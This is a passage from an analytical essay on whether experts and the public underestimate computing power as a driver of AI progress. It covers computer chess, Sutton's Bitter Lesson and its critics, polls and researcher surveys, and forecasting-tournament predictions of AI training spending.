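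Many specialists were unhappy that computation had won. Richard Sutton (2019) recalls in *The Bitter Lesson* that most computer-chess researchers had tried to give their programs a human understanding of the game, and that they were "not good losers". They said "brute force" might have won this time, but it wasn't a general strategy or how people played chess. Sutton, known for his work on learning by trial and error, wrote this 22 years later to argue for a thesis, but McCarthy's own words support his account. McCarthy complained that chess programs were "substituting large amounts of computation for understanding", and compared computer chess contests to geneticists racing their fruit flies. If a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, he wrote, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently.

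People who dismissed Deep Blue as brute force if anything gave computing power too much credit for the victory, because they overlooked pruning and everything else that IBM's programmers had done. But they denied that winning this way counted as progress towards intelligence. No measurement can refute that judgement, since it concerns what AI research is for. They also had a point about generality, because Deep Blue's special chips could only play chess. The judgement becomes a mistake about computing power only when someone infers from it that heavy computation will fail at other tasks.

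### Old programs on new machines

The 1997 match doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to hardware and how much to software, because IBM had improved both at once. Rating lists have the same problem. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a very regular rise in the ratings of the best programs, interrupted in 2008 by a jump worth about four years of progress. New hardware in the contest and better software each caused part of the jump. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a search of one large rating list found no old program that had been run on a modern computer.

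*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes two matches to separate the causes of that progress. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and researchers measure how little compute the new program needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and they measure how much compute the old program needs to win. If better software reduced the compute needed by the same factor on every computer, both matches would show the same factor.

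The test mentioned earlier, in which a modern program played at a world champion's level on a 1994 desktop computer, is of the first kind. hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang*, concluded from it that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about a hundred, equivalent to ten years of hardware progress. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used hippke's graphs for a comparison with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 computer world championship, in a comment under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He found that software from about two decades later would have let a team win that title with a fiftieth of the compute, while hardware from two decades later would have cut the cost of the compute by far more than a factor of a thousand. Measured in orders of magnitude, hardware therefore accounts for at least 64% of the combined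 improvement.

Christiano then asked what it would take to play at the level of 2015. Software looked far more important by this measure, because no practical amount of extra compute would raise the old program to that standard. Both answers are correct because they address different questions. Better chips explain how 1995-level play could have been cheaper, while the strength of the 2015 programs also depended on better software.

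Chess programs may also run unusually well on old computers. According to hippke, chess programs that use neural networks lose more performance on slow hardware than classical ones do. Other tasks need more memory or faster responses than an old computer can provide. *Measuring hardware overhang* gives the example of a self-driving car, which could not run on an Atari.

### The same story in other fields

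Sutton sees the same pattern in speech recognition, vision and Go as in computer chess. In the 1970s DARPA, a research agency of the US military, sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some teams built in knowledge of words, the sounds of the language and the human vocal tract. Others used *hidden Markov models*, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. These statistical programs did much more calculation, and they won. Over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate all of language processing. *Deep learning*, which trains neural networks with many layers, later used even more calculation and less built-in knowledge.

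Vision researchers first wrote programs that searched for edges, simple solid shapes, or distinctive patches of an image. Deep networks now learn which features matter. Moravec had thought the case for more computing power was strongest in fields like vision. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he accepts that the hardware of the time might be enough for reasoning, but calls the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

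Computers took about twenty years longer to beat the best players at Go than at chess. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves, so even a fast computer can't search every line. In 2007 McCarthy thought Go programs were weak because nobody understood how human players divide the board into separate fights, analyse each one and consider how they interact. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, although nobody had programmed that skill into it. AlphaGo combined search with a network that estimated the chance of winning from any position. The network had learned from games the program played against itself. It may have learned something like the mechanism McCarthy wanted, but it did so through computation.

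Language models also fit the pattern, though most of the evidence came after Sutton's essay. The first large-scale scaling laws appeared a year later, and developers then improved their models largely by training one general design on more text with more compute, without writing grammar rules into the models.

The history of speech and vision here comes mainly from Sutton, who chose cases in which heavy computation succeeded, so it can't show how often heavy computation failed. It also doesn't establish that faster computers would have been enough without inventions such as hidden Markov models, learning by self-play and the Transformer. Still, in the cases covered, experts repeatedly expected hand-built knowledge to beat general methods and were wrong.

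### The bitter lesson and a better one

Sutton attributes this mistake to the short length of research projects. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but not fast enough to matter much within a single project. At Moravec's rate of tenfold every five years, the computing power available for a given budget grows only fourfold in three years. A researcher who needs results by then will treat computing power as fixed, which leaves building in human knowledge as one of the few ways to do better. This helps in the short run, and researchers enjoy it. Over a twenty-year career, however, the same rate gives ten thousand times the computing power. Programs full of hand-written knowledge make poor use of it, and their progress levels off. They are then overtaken by programs that use search and learning, the two methods that can take advantage of almost any amount of computation.

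His second lesson is that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods that let a program discover things for itself.

Sutton mentions psychological causes, such as researchers' commitment to approaches they have already worked on, but most of his argument doesn't depend on them. Researchers can each make sensible choices for the next three years and still, as a field, neglect what matters over the next twenty. The argument also implies that researchers should take compute more seriously when it grows faster. If it grows fivefold a year, it increases 125-fold over a three-year project, which is too much for researchers to treat compute as fixed.

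The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied the following week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that human ingenuity was no less important but was now applied elsewhere. Convolutional networks, deep learning's great success in vision, recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture because people designed them to. He thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose each network's design, plan its training and label its data. Where they leave knowledge out, the results can be poor. One network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no human driver would make, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

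Brooks also thought the growth of computing power faced obstacles. Only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks. Some chip designers were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was stretching from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a brain needs 20. Special chips could save energy, but they would tie their owners to one kind of network. The better lesson, in his view, was to count all the resources a solution requires, including human work.

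Later results in vision fit Sutton's view better. In 2020 Google researchers led by Alexey Dosovitskiy trained an ordinary Transformer to recognise images, without the convolutional design that Brooks had praised. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on modest amounts of data, but better when trained on about 300 million images. The knowledge built into the convolutional design helped until there was enough data and compute to replace it, as Sutton would have predicted.

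Brooks was right that designers still matter. People devised both the Transformer and Hoffmann's rule for dividing a compute budget. But both are general methods that make scale more useful, as Sutton recommended, and neither contains any knowledge of language. Sutton also wanted programs that discover things "like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models learn from text that people have written, so they support his argument about computation better than they fulfill that hope.

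Brooks's warning was a poor guide to growth. The training compute of frontier models kept doubling about twice a year even as improvement in single chips slowed, because companies bought far more chips and chips better suited to the work. Someone who read his post in 2019 and concluded that compute would soon stop growing would have made the growth error by relying on an eminent specialist. Brooks was right about who could afford the compute, since the largest training runs now cost far more than any university department can pay.

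He also wrote in his post that specialised designs were "much more in vogue" than massive computation at a US National Academy of Sciences workshop on deep learning earlier that month, and that massive computation appealed more to newcomers to the field. This is one participant's impression, but it suggests that specialists were still divided in 2019.

### The hardware lottery

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has a different explanation for why researchers overlooked the role of hardware. For decades, chipmakers doubled the density of general-purpose chips about every two years. A new chip design typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two or three years, so machine-learning researchers had no influence over what the chip companies built. They came to treat hardware as something to work around. Hooker argues that it nevertheless determined which of their ideas succeeded. She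 uses the term *hardware lottery* for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are as good or better.

Her main example is deep learning, for which she says most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989. *Backpropagation*, the procedure that works out how to adjust each number in a network to reduce its error, dates from 1963, and others reinvented it twice. But training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors do slowly because they handle few operations at a time. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, do thousands of simple operations at once, and researchers began to train networks on them in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics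 chips.

The kind of compute matters as well as the amount. Researchers in the 1990s had too little computing power, and what they had was not of a kind that neural networks could use efficiently. This is also a reason for caution about Sutton's history, since methods that scale well on today's chips may have won partly because the chips suit them. Hooker cites *capsule networks*, an alternative design for vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on graphics chips. Nobody knows how good such designs would be if the chip industry had spent decades building chips for them.

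Hooker says that researchers mostly ignored hardware, but her evidence is historical and she didn't survey them. If she is right, even people who knew what a graphics chip was could describe the history of deep learning as a series of advances in algorithms. The field itself made it easy for non-specialists to mistakenly credit the 2012 breakthrough to a brilliant new idea.

### The dispute of 2021

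In his 2021 essay, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized the common practice of forecasting human-level AI by estimating how much computing the brain does and asking when computers will match it. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would forecast AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He argued that an AI system will use computation differently from a brain, just as it uses electricity differently, and that how much compute it needs depends on how well its designers understand what they are doing.

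In the most popular comment under the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and human labour by only a few. He said forecasters should consider compute, labour and time, but give compute "pride of place" because it had changed the most. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, objected that this was the wrong comparison. A research team that never grows still produces new ideas every year, she argued, so algorithms can improve rapidly even when labour grows slowly. Shulman replied that experiments with old and new software, and with scaling, also tended to show that hardware contributed more.

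Kosoy asked whether more compute could ever make alpha-beta pruning a match for AlphaGo, or let a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that gave stock replies, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu, another participant, suggested that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mainly extend that range. He therefore preferred to credit most of the later improvement to compute, even though the new algorithm had made that compute usable. He was in effect counting the algorithm's contribution first, which left the larger share for compute. Kosoy doubted that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms.

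Charlie Steiner added that a fixed chess program's rating rises slowly as compute grows exponentially, so the falling price of computation doesn't by itself show that hardware drives progress. Shulman answered that new algorithms work badly on old hardware, which suggests that much software progress consists of adapting to faster computers. Steiner replied that the modern chess program Stockfish beat historical programs on the same hardware, except on computers so old that they lacked the memory to load it.

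They also disagreed about Moravec's record. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imaginary Moravec who in 1988 predicts strong AI around 2010. Christiano called this uncharitable and quoted *Mind Children*, in which Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to be powerful enough before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to catch up by 2030. The pseudonymous writer gwern argued that Moravec had thought the research could begin only once such hardware existed. Shulman thought Moravec's methods looked good for such a hard problem, but admitted that AI was years behind the forecasts and that hardware had improved more slowly than Moravec expected.

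Compute can deserve a central place in a forecast even if it didn't cause most of the progress. Its past growth is fairly easy to measure and its near future fairly easy to project, whereas nobody knows when the next breakthrough like the Transformer will arrive. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, because a good forecast of compute is little help in predicting dates unless the forecaster also knows how much compute is enough. Nor does giving compute little weight in forecasts have to mean expecting slow progress. According to *Biological Anchors*, a later review of the dispute, Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Ajeya Cotra, whose report he was attacking and who put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2052.

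### Is it still a lay bias?

If researchers who worked with computers every day underestimated what more computing power could do, ignorance of computers can't have been the whole reason. But many of their reasons came from their jobs. They had short projects to finish, funders to reassure, years spent on hand-built methods and no say in the design of chips. Non-specialists don't have these reasons, so the history of the field doesn't show that they make the same mistake, and if they do, the cause may be different. The likeliest shared cause is what Moravec called snobbery and Sutton described as a preference for human-centred methods, since anyone can find an insight more admirable than a large machine.

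Lay people may also have learned the mistake from experts. McCarthy, a founder of the field, wrote in a 2007 article "for the layman" that computers had been fast enough for thirty years, though he made clear that this was his own opinion and that others disagreed. A reader who trusted this good source would have given compute too little weight out of ignorance rather than bias.

A LessWrong review of *The Bitter Lesson* calls its message "obvious to unbiased onlookers" and "resisted by biased insiders". The reviewer has a point, since somebody who has never written a chess program has no method to defend. But the remark comes with no evidence of what onlookers believed before the results were known, and many things look obvious in hindsight.

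Expert opinion, the standard for judging lay people, can also change a great deal over time. A member of the public who agreed with McCarthy in 1976 would have looked well informed, but the same opinion would have looked odd beside the answers that AI researchers gave Gelles and colleagues in 2022.

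## What do the public and researchers say drives AI progress?

Surveyors have asked researchers how much particular inputs contributed to AI progress, but the most relevant questions they have asked the public are about how a chatbot works. The public's answers give some idea of which explanations for progress would occur to people, but they don't directly show what people think made chatbots better.

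### What people think a chatbot does

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.2 percentage points. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, analyses the full dataset. Most respondents knew what chatbots are for, since 86% said that they write and answer questions with text. Far fewer knew how. The poll offered four descriptions of what an AI system does when someone asks it a question:

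| Description | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

The second description is the most accurate. Regular AI users did no better than everyone else, with 27% choosing that description and 44% choosing the database.

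Another question was about how AI systems learn to write. Of the respondents, 39% said the systems read huge amounts of text, which is roughly right, while 33% said programmers wrote down rules and 23% said people typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users did better on this question. If everyone answered both questions, at least 11% of respondents knew that the system had read a lot of text but didn't think it predicts words. Perhaps they imagine that a chatbot stores what it has read and finds the right passage when somebody asks a question.

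### Why a lookup table has no place for training

If a chatbot worked by looking up stored answers, its owners could improve it only by adding or correcting answers. A computer a thousand times as powerful would return the same answers faster. A chatbot that followed a script would also improve only when somebody wrote a better script. Building either one takes a lot of human work and very little calculation, so neither has an equivalent of training compute.

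A language model predicts text instead of looking up answers in a list, and its developers can get better predictions from the same training text by using a larger model and more computation. A person needs at least a rough understanding of this to see why more chips would make the answers better as well as faster. Someone who thinks the model searches a database will probably attribute progress to more information, and someone who thinks it follows a script will probably credit the people who wrote the script.

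This is an inference from how the machines work, since the poll didn't ask what had made chatbots better. It also has exceptions, because someone who imagines an enormous database may well think it needs enormous computers, and so give computing power a large role for the wrong reason. The database answer isn't completely wrong either, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and some respondents may have had that in mind.

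Even people who answer correctly may give little weight to compute. They can know that a chatbot predicts words without knowing that learning to predict them takes an enormous amount of calculation, or how fast that amount has grown.

### A low weight or no view at all?

The four shares in the table add up to 100%, so there is no separate share for people who didn't know. Random guessing would have produced the right description 25% of the time, and the actual 28% is within the margin of error of that. The answers weren't random, since seven times as many people chose the database as chose the human writer. But the poll can't distinguish people who had long believed in the database from people who first considered the question when they read the options.

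Other evidence suggests that many people have no settled idea of how AI works. *Where Information Comes From*, an interview study in the United States and India by CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, found that people lacked clear words for how chatbots process information and fell back on human ones like "thinking" and "reading". The most accurate option in the Searchlight question about learning also used the word "read", so some respondents may have chosen it because it sounded natural. When the polling company YouGov tested Americans on the abbreviation "LLM" (large language model) in April 2026, 34% identified it correctly, as did 41% of those who use AI every day. People can understand the technology without knowing the abbreviation, but the result is further evidence that familiarity with a product is a poor guide to technical knowledge.

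In a survey, people with no view about computing power can look as if they think it matters little. Suppose Dana has never wondered why chatbots improved. If an interviewer asks her what made them better, she may say "clever programmers" and never mention computers. If the interviewer instead asks whether more powerful computers were important, she will probably say yes, because it sounds reasonable. Only the first answer looks like underweighting, though she knows the same amount in both cases.

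Open questions don't suggest answers to people, but they mostly measure what comes to mind easily. Gottfried and colleagues let respondents name any technology they associated with AI and published every category that at least 3% mentioned. None of the categories was chips or data centres. The closest was the internet and technology in general, including computers and phones, at 4%. Respondents may still know that AI depends on computing hardware, just as most people know that cars need petrol but would mention a make first if asked what they associate with cars.

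### Data centres as a cause and as a cost

Data centres could change this by making compute visible. Few people have seen a training run, but a data centre may be built near their town and compete with them for electricity.

The available polling is about what AI costs the public. In a 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans how they expected AI to affect seven areas. Only 14% expected a positive effect on household utility costs, compared with 57% for medical research. A ScienceBlog journalist writing about the survey suggests that local opposition to the industry probably reflects practical concerns about bills and utilities, along with a broader unease. The 14% figure doesn't establish this, because the other 86% includes anyone who expected no effect or wasn't sure.

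Even people who are sure that AI is raising their electricity bill may not connect the electricity with better AI. Answering users' questions does take a great deal of power, but they may assume that all the power goes to this, and that a company needs more data centres only because it has more customers. On this view, a company with half as many data centres would have a slower or busier chatbot that was just as clever. People can therefore worry about AI's use of water, land and power without thinking that training compute makes AI better.

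Some people may infer on their own that computing power drives AI progress. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats developers' decisions to dramatically increase the computation and data they use for training as evidence that scale matters. A newspaper reader could similarly reason that companies wouldn't spend so much on chips unless the chips improved the product. But they could also conclude that the companies are serving more customers or are caught up in a bubble. To find out which of these conclusions is common, a pollster would have to ask people what they think data centres are for, not just whether they want one nearby.

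### What researchers said about each input

Researchers have answered much more direct questions. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%. It asked them to imagine that one input had grown less in the past and to estimate how much less progress AI would have made. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives the wording and the medians:

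| Input | What respondents had to imagine | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | The cost of computing fell by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 60% |
| Training data | Half as much effort went into larger and more available datasets | 50% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much money | 35% |
| Researcher effort | Half as much effort, for example from half as many researchers | 25% |

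Hardware came first, so these researchers don't seem to have neglected it as Moravec accused his colleagues of doing in 1976. The order also fits an early estimate by Katja Grace, who later led these surveys. She studied progress in six areas, including chess, Go and the factorization of large numbers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites her 2013 estimate that better algorithms contributed between 50% and 100% as much as hardware. Hardware would then account for between half and two-thirds of the combined gains.

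But the cuts described in the questions were not the same size. In the hardware question, a given sum of money buys a quarter as much computing by the end of the period, whereas funding and researcher effort fall by half. If each of the two halvings in hardware had the same effect, one halving would reduce progress by 30%, which is between the figures for researcher effort and funding. So hardware may have come first partly because respondents had to imagine a larger cut to it.

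The medians can't be shares of credit either, because they add up to 220%. The simple formula from the first section adds the growth of compute to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Under that formula, halving algorithmic progress would remove half of all progress only if algorithms had produced all of it, yet the median answer was 50%. For hardware, a fivefold fall in cost is 54% of a twentyfold fall on a logarithmic scale, so respondents had to imagine losing 46% of the improvement. Even if cheaper hardware had caused all progress, the loss would be 46%, but the median answer was 60%.

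The respondents may still have reasoned well. If the Transformer's advantage grows with compute, it would have contributed less in a world with less compute, and respondents could reasonably count that loss under both hardware and algorithms. They may also have measured progress on another scale. If some ability had grown a hundredfold, halving the orders of magnitude would leave only tenfold growth, which is 90% less. Or they may just have chosen a number that felt large. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

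When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues, cheaper computing again ranked first. Algorithms, which had tied for second a year earlier, ranked last with researcher effort. Opinions about every input varied widely, and the averages were fairly close. Grace and colleagues conclude that this "cuts against a common narrative that progress in cheap computing is the dominant driver".

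That conclusion is hard to rely on, because they suspected that many of the people who answered 0% or 100% had misunderstood the question. If the same proportion of respondents gave such answers for every input, those answers would pull all five averages closer together and hide real differences. The question also covers only the price of computing, so a researcher could think, without contradiction, that compute mattered enormously but cheaper chips mattered only moderately.

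The surveys were otherwise carefully run. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team tested questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and in 2023 respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, so the medians for different inputs come partly from different people.

### How much the wording matters

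Even experts give very different answers to questions that seem to mean nearly the same thing. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave an even chance within 45 years. A subset of respondents answered about the automation of every occupation instead, and their forecast was 122 years. (That survey also asked about inputs such as hardware, but the paper doesn't report the answers.)

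The same thing happened in 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year by which machines would have a given chance of being able to do every task, and others for the chance by a given year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. If the form of a question can double experts' estimates of the time remaining, a difference between 60% for hardware and 50% for algorithms is too small to mean much.

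### Unlimited compute and general intelligence

*Forecasting Transformative AI* asked how much faster AI would progress if all researchers had unlimited computing resources. The survey took place at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and produced 164 complete responses. In total, 51.2% of respondents expected the rate of progress to at least double. This is weaker support for the importance of compute than it may seem, because unlimited compute is an extreme assumption and nearly half the respondents didn't expect it to double the rate.

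They gave these answers just after seeing a chart of how quickly training compute had grown over the previous six years. The chart could have made compute seem more important, which makes the modest answers more surprising. But the first large-scale scaling laws for language models came two years later, so respondents had much less reason than researchers have now to expect one general design to keep improving with scale. Some may also have been thinking of their own work, where unlimited compute would end the wait for experiments but wouldn't supply new ideas or data.

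In a more recent survey, researchers appear to dismiss the importance of compute. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, reported the survey of 475 researchers in 2025. In it, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks).

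This question, like the one Gelles and colleagues asked about the next decade, is about the future. A researcher who attributes 80% of progress since 2012 to compute may still think that general intelligence requires an idea nobody has had yet. She would answer "very unlikely" without underestimating the role of compute.

### Can the two groups be compared?

In these surveys, the public and researchers never answered the same question about the causes of progress, so the results don't show that the public gives compute less weight than researchers do. When made to choose, many members of the public pick a description of chatbots in which training plays no role. Researchers, when asked about hardware, say that progress would have been much slower if hardware hadn't improved, and the public might say the same if asked.

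In the 2023 survey, 55% of the researchers asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. This opinion about other people's concerns is not evidence of what those people believe about compute.

Putting AI Impacts' hardware question to the public would create a new problem, because the question begins by telling respondents that the cost of computing has fallen by a factor of 20. Researchers probably know this already, but many lay people would be hearing it for the first time, and not knowing it might be why they had overlooked compute.

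## Do forecasters underestimate the growth of computing power and its effects?

Forecasting contests have asked non-specialists to predict dollar figures and dates related to computing power, and we can now check some of their answers. Most of these questions test for the growth error, which is expecting the supply of compute to grow more slowly than it will. The contestants think harder about predictions than most people do, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their mistakes.

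### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons and climate change.

The tournament had four stages and 172 questions. Its 169 participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and summarised their reasons for each forecast. They had incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views on the main subject, the risk of a global catastrophe.

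Three of the questions were about the money, hardware and algorithms that go into AI systems. One was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Another was the lowest price of a billion operations per second of computing speed on a common processor. The third was how much less compute developers would need to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

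Only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered the questions on compute. Just five or six of those experts specialised in AI, so the experts' figures come mainly from people who study other dangers or existential risk in general.

### What they expected developers to spend

The median superforecaster expected the largest experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of compute, while the median expert expected $60 million. Hadshar calculated in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply spending that doubles every 8.4 years. At that rate, which is less than 9% a year, the cost would reach only about $300 million by 2050.

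The superforecasters probably expected spending to grow faster at first. In *Language models surprised us* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, whose own forecasts of compute were much higher, puts the two groups' median forecasts of spending in 2030 at around $100–180 million. If the lower figure is the superforecasters', they expected spending to double in about four years at first, and then only every 12 or 13 years after 2030.

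In a second post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar set the forecasts beside figures that Epoch AI used in 2023:

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 6.4–11% | 5.7–19.5% | 34–91% |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold | 1.6- to 4.5-fold |

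The forecasters' ranges are 90% intervals, while Epoch's are 80% intervals extrapolated from past trends. At Epoch's rates, spending would double every 1.1 to 2.4 years, rising from $60 million in 2023 to between $470 million and $5.6 billion in 2030. Even the bottom of that range is more than twice what either group expected.

The comparison for 2050 is less unfavorable to the superforecasters. At Epoch's fastest rate, the largest training run that year would cost about twenty times the world economy's current annual output, so anyone forecasting that far ahead has to assume that growth slows at some point. But Epoch's slowest rate would still put the cost at about $160 billion, more than 500 times the superforecasters' figure.

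### What developers spent

The superforecasters' figure for 2024 was out of date within months. Epoch based its $60 million figure on an estimate of what OpenAI had spent to train GPT-4, which was released in March 2023, less than five months after forecasting closed. OpenAI had probably spent much of that money while the tournament was still running, but outsiders didn't know how much. The superforecasters therefore seem to have been wrong about what was already being spent, as well as about future spending.

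A later, higher figure comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website that asks its users to predict the cost of the largest training run at several dates. In *Most expensive AI training run by year*, it settled the question for the earliest date, probably the end of 2024, at $178 million. That is five times the superforecasters' median and three times the experts', and about equal to the higher of those groups' medians for 2030. Metaculus users also guessed too low, with a median of about $128 million, but the result fell within the middle half of their forecast.

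Companies' total spending has risen sharply since then. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. This total includes the cost of experiments and of answering customers' questions, so it isn't the cost of a single training run. Still, a company spending at that rate would spend the superforecasters' figure for 2050 in about three days.

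### Why the teams guessed low

The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar quotes at length, show more clearly than the numbers what kind of mistake this was. One team said its lower estimates "anchor on present project costs with a modest multiplier", while its higher estimates assumed that spending would grow quickly towards what technology companies could afford or what governments had spent on megaprojects.

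The multiplier implied fairly fast growth. Another team thought training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. Going from $10 million at the end of 2022 to $35 million two years later would require spending to grow by 87% a year, which is near the top of Epoch's range. The error for 2024 therefore came mostly from the starting point. For later dates, the growth rate matters far more. Someone who began with the correct $178 million but applied the superforecasters' long-run growth would still expect only about $290 million in 2030.

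Costs had seemed flat partly because an earlier estimate of the trend was too steep. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. One team calculated that, at that rate, the largest experiment of 2021 should have cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion, and pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. According to a note by AI Impacts that the team cited, the trend would require $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the biggest companies' entire budgets. The team was right that this pace couldn't last, but the doubling time of about six months found in later data is still very fast.

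Some of the reasons came from the latest research. Hoffmann and colleagues had just shown that developers were training models that were too large on too little text. One team concluded that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", since bigger models would waste money if suitable text was running out. This was a sensible reading of the evidence in 2022, and only someone who followed the field would have thought of it, but developers then found more text than the team expected.

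Several teams thought that cheaper chips and better algorithms would reduce the cost of training, perhaps even after 2030. That would happen if developers kept training equally capable models. In practice, they have used the savings to train larger models and have also raised their budgets. Whether they do so depends on how much they expect to gain from scale, and one team reported that some of its members "don't expect much profit from increased spending on AI training". On that view, researchers had perhaps trained large models to impress people, and companies would soon spend less. These forecasters may have underestimated the growth of computing power because they had first underestimated its effects, since nobody would pay for much more of it if it achieved little.

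The teams also cited budget cuts at Meta and Google, the impracticality of training runs longer than a few months, and a possible shift to systems made of many small parts as reasons to expect a slowdown. Their arguments for higher spending included competition between rich companies and a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Between them, the teams thought of most of the relevant considerations but gave too much weight to those that suggested a slowdown.

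Many forecasters misjudged the price of computing simply because they did not know the current price. One team said that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied only on an outdated Wikipedia article, cited in the question's description, that left out Nvidia's specialised AI hardware. As a result, most of them predicted future prices higher than those already achieved. A link to better data might have corrected much of this error.

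The forecasts may not reflect anchoring, the bias in which people adjust too little from a starting value, even though the team uses the word "anchor". Experimenters demonstrate that bias by changing the starting value and checking whether people's estimates follow it, and nobody did that here. A forecaster who believes that growth is about to stop will also give a figure close to today's.

Discussion didn't correct the underestimates. Lukas Finnveden, who consulted the tournament's full report, says in a comment under Cotra's essay that the experts began with much higher forecasts of spending than the superforecasters and lowered them after talking to others. The superforecasters raised theirs, but by less. The experts would have done better to keep their original forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, suspected that superforecasters tend to defer to one another, though he based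 this on his own impressions.

### Cotra's billion-dollar run

Cotra had made a very different forecast two years before the tournament. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, she estimated how much compute it would take to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and then forecast when somebody could afford it. According to Hadshar, she expected a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months.

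She based the later figures on what companies could pay. The largest technology companies had $50–100 billion in cash and were worth about ten times as much, and she thought they could borrow up to half their value for a promising enough project. That made a project costing hundreds of billions of dollars possible by 2040. She assumed that the whole project would cost two to ten times as much as the compute for the final training run, which left about $100 billion for that run. Spending would have to double about every two years to rise from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years. In the longer term, she capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest country's yearly output, after comparing it with the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

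Her method has its own weaknesses. It estimates what a company could spend, which is an upper limit, and most companies never borrow half their value for one project. Her early forecasts also look too high. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million training run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million one by the end of 2021, but GPT-3, the best-known large model of 2020, cost under $5 million. She might still have been right about secret runs, which she thought were several times larger than published ones. In 2022, after technology shares had fallen, she said a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely.

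In August 2023 Cotra nevertheless wrote that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025, and that experts and superforecasters were "massively underestimating future spending on training runs". Her date may have been too early, since Metaculus users' median forecasts for the two dates after the one Metaculus resolved were $379 million and $873 million. But on these figures she was probably wrong by a factor of two or three for the middle of the decade, compared with a factor of five for the superforecasters' 2024 forecast. She also made her original forecast two years before they made theirs.

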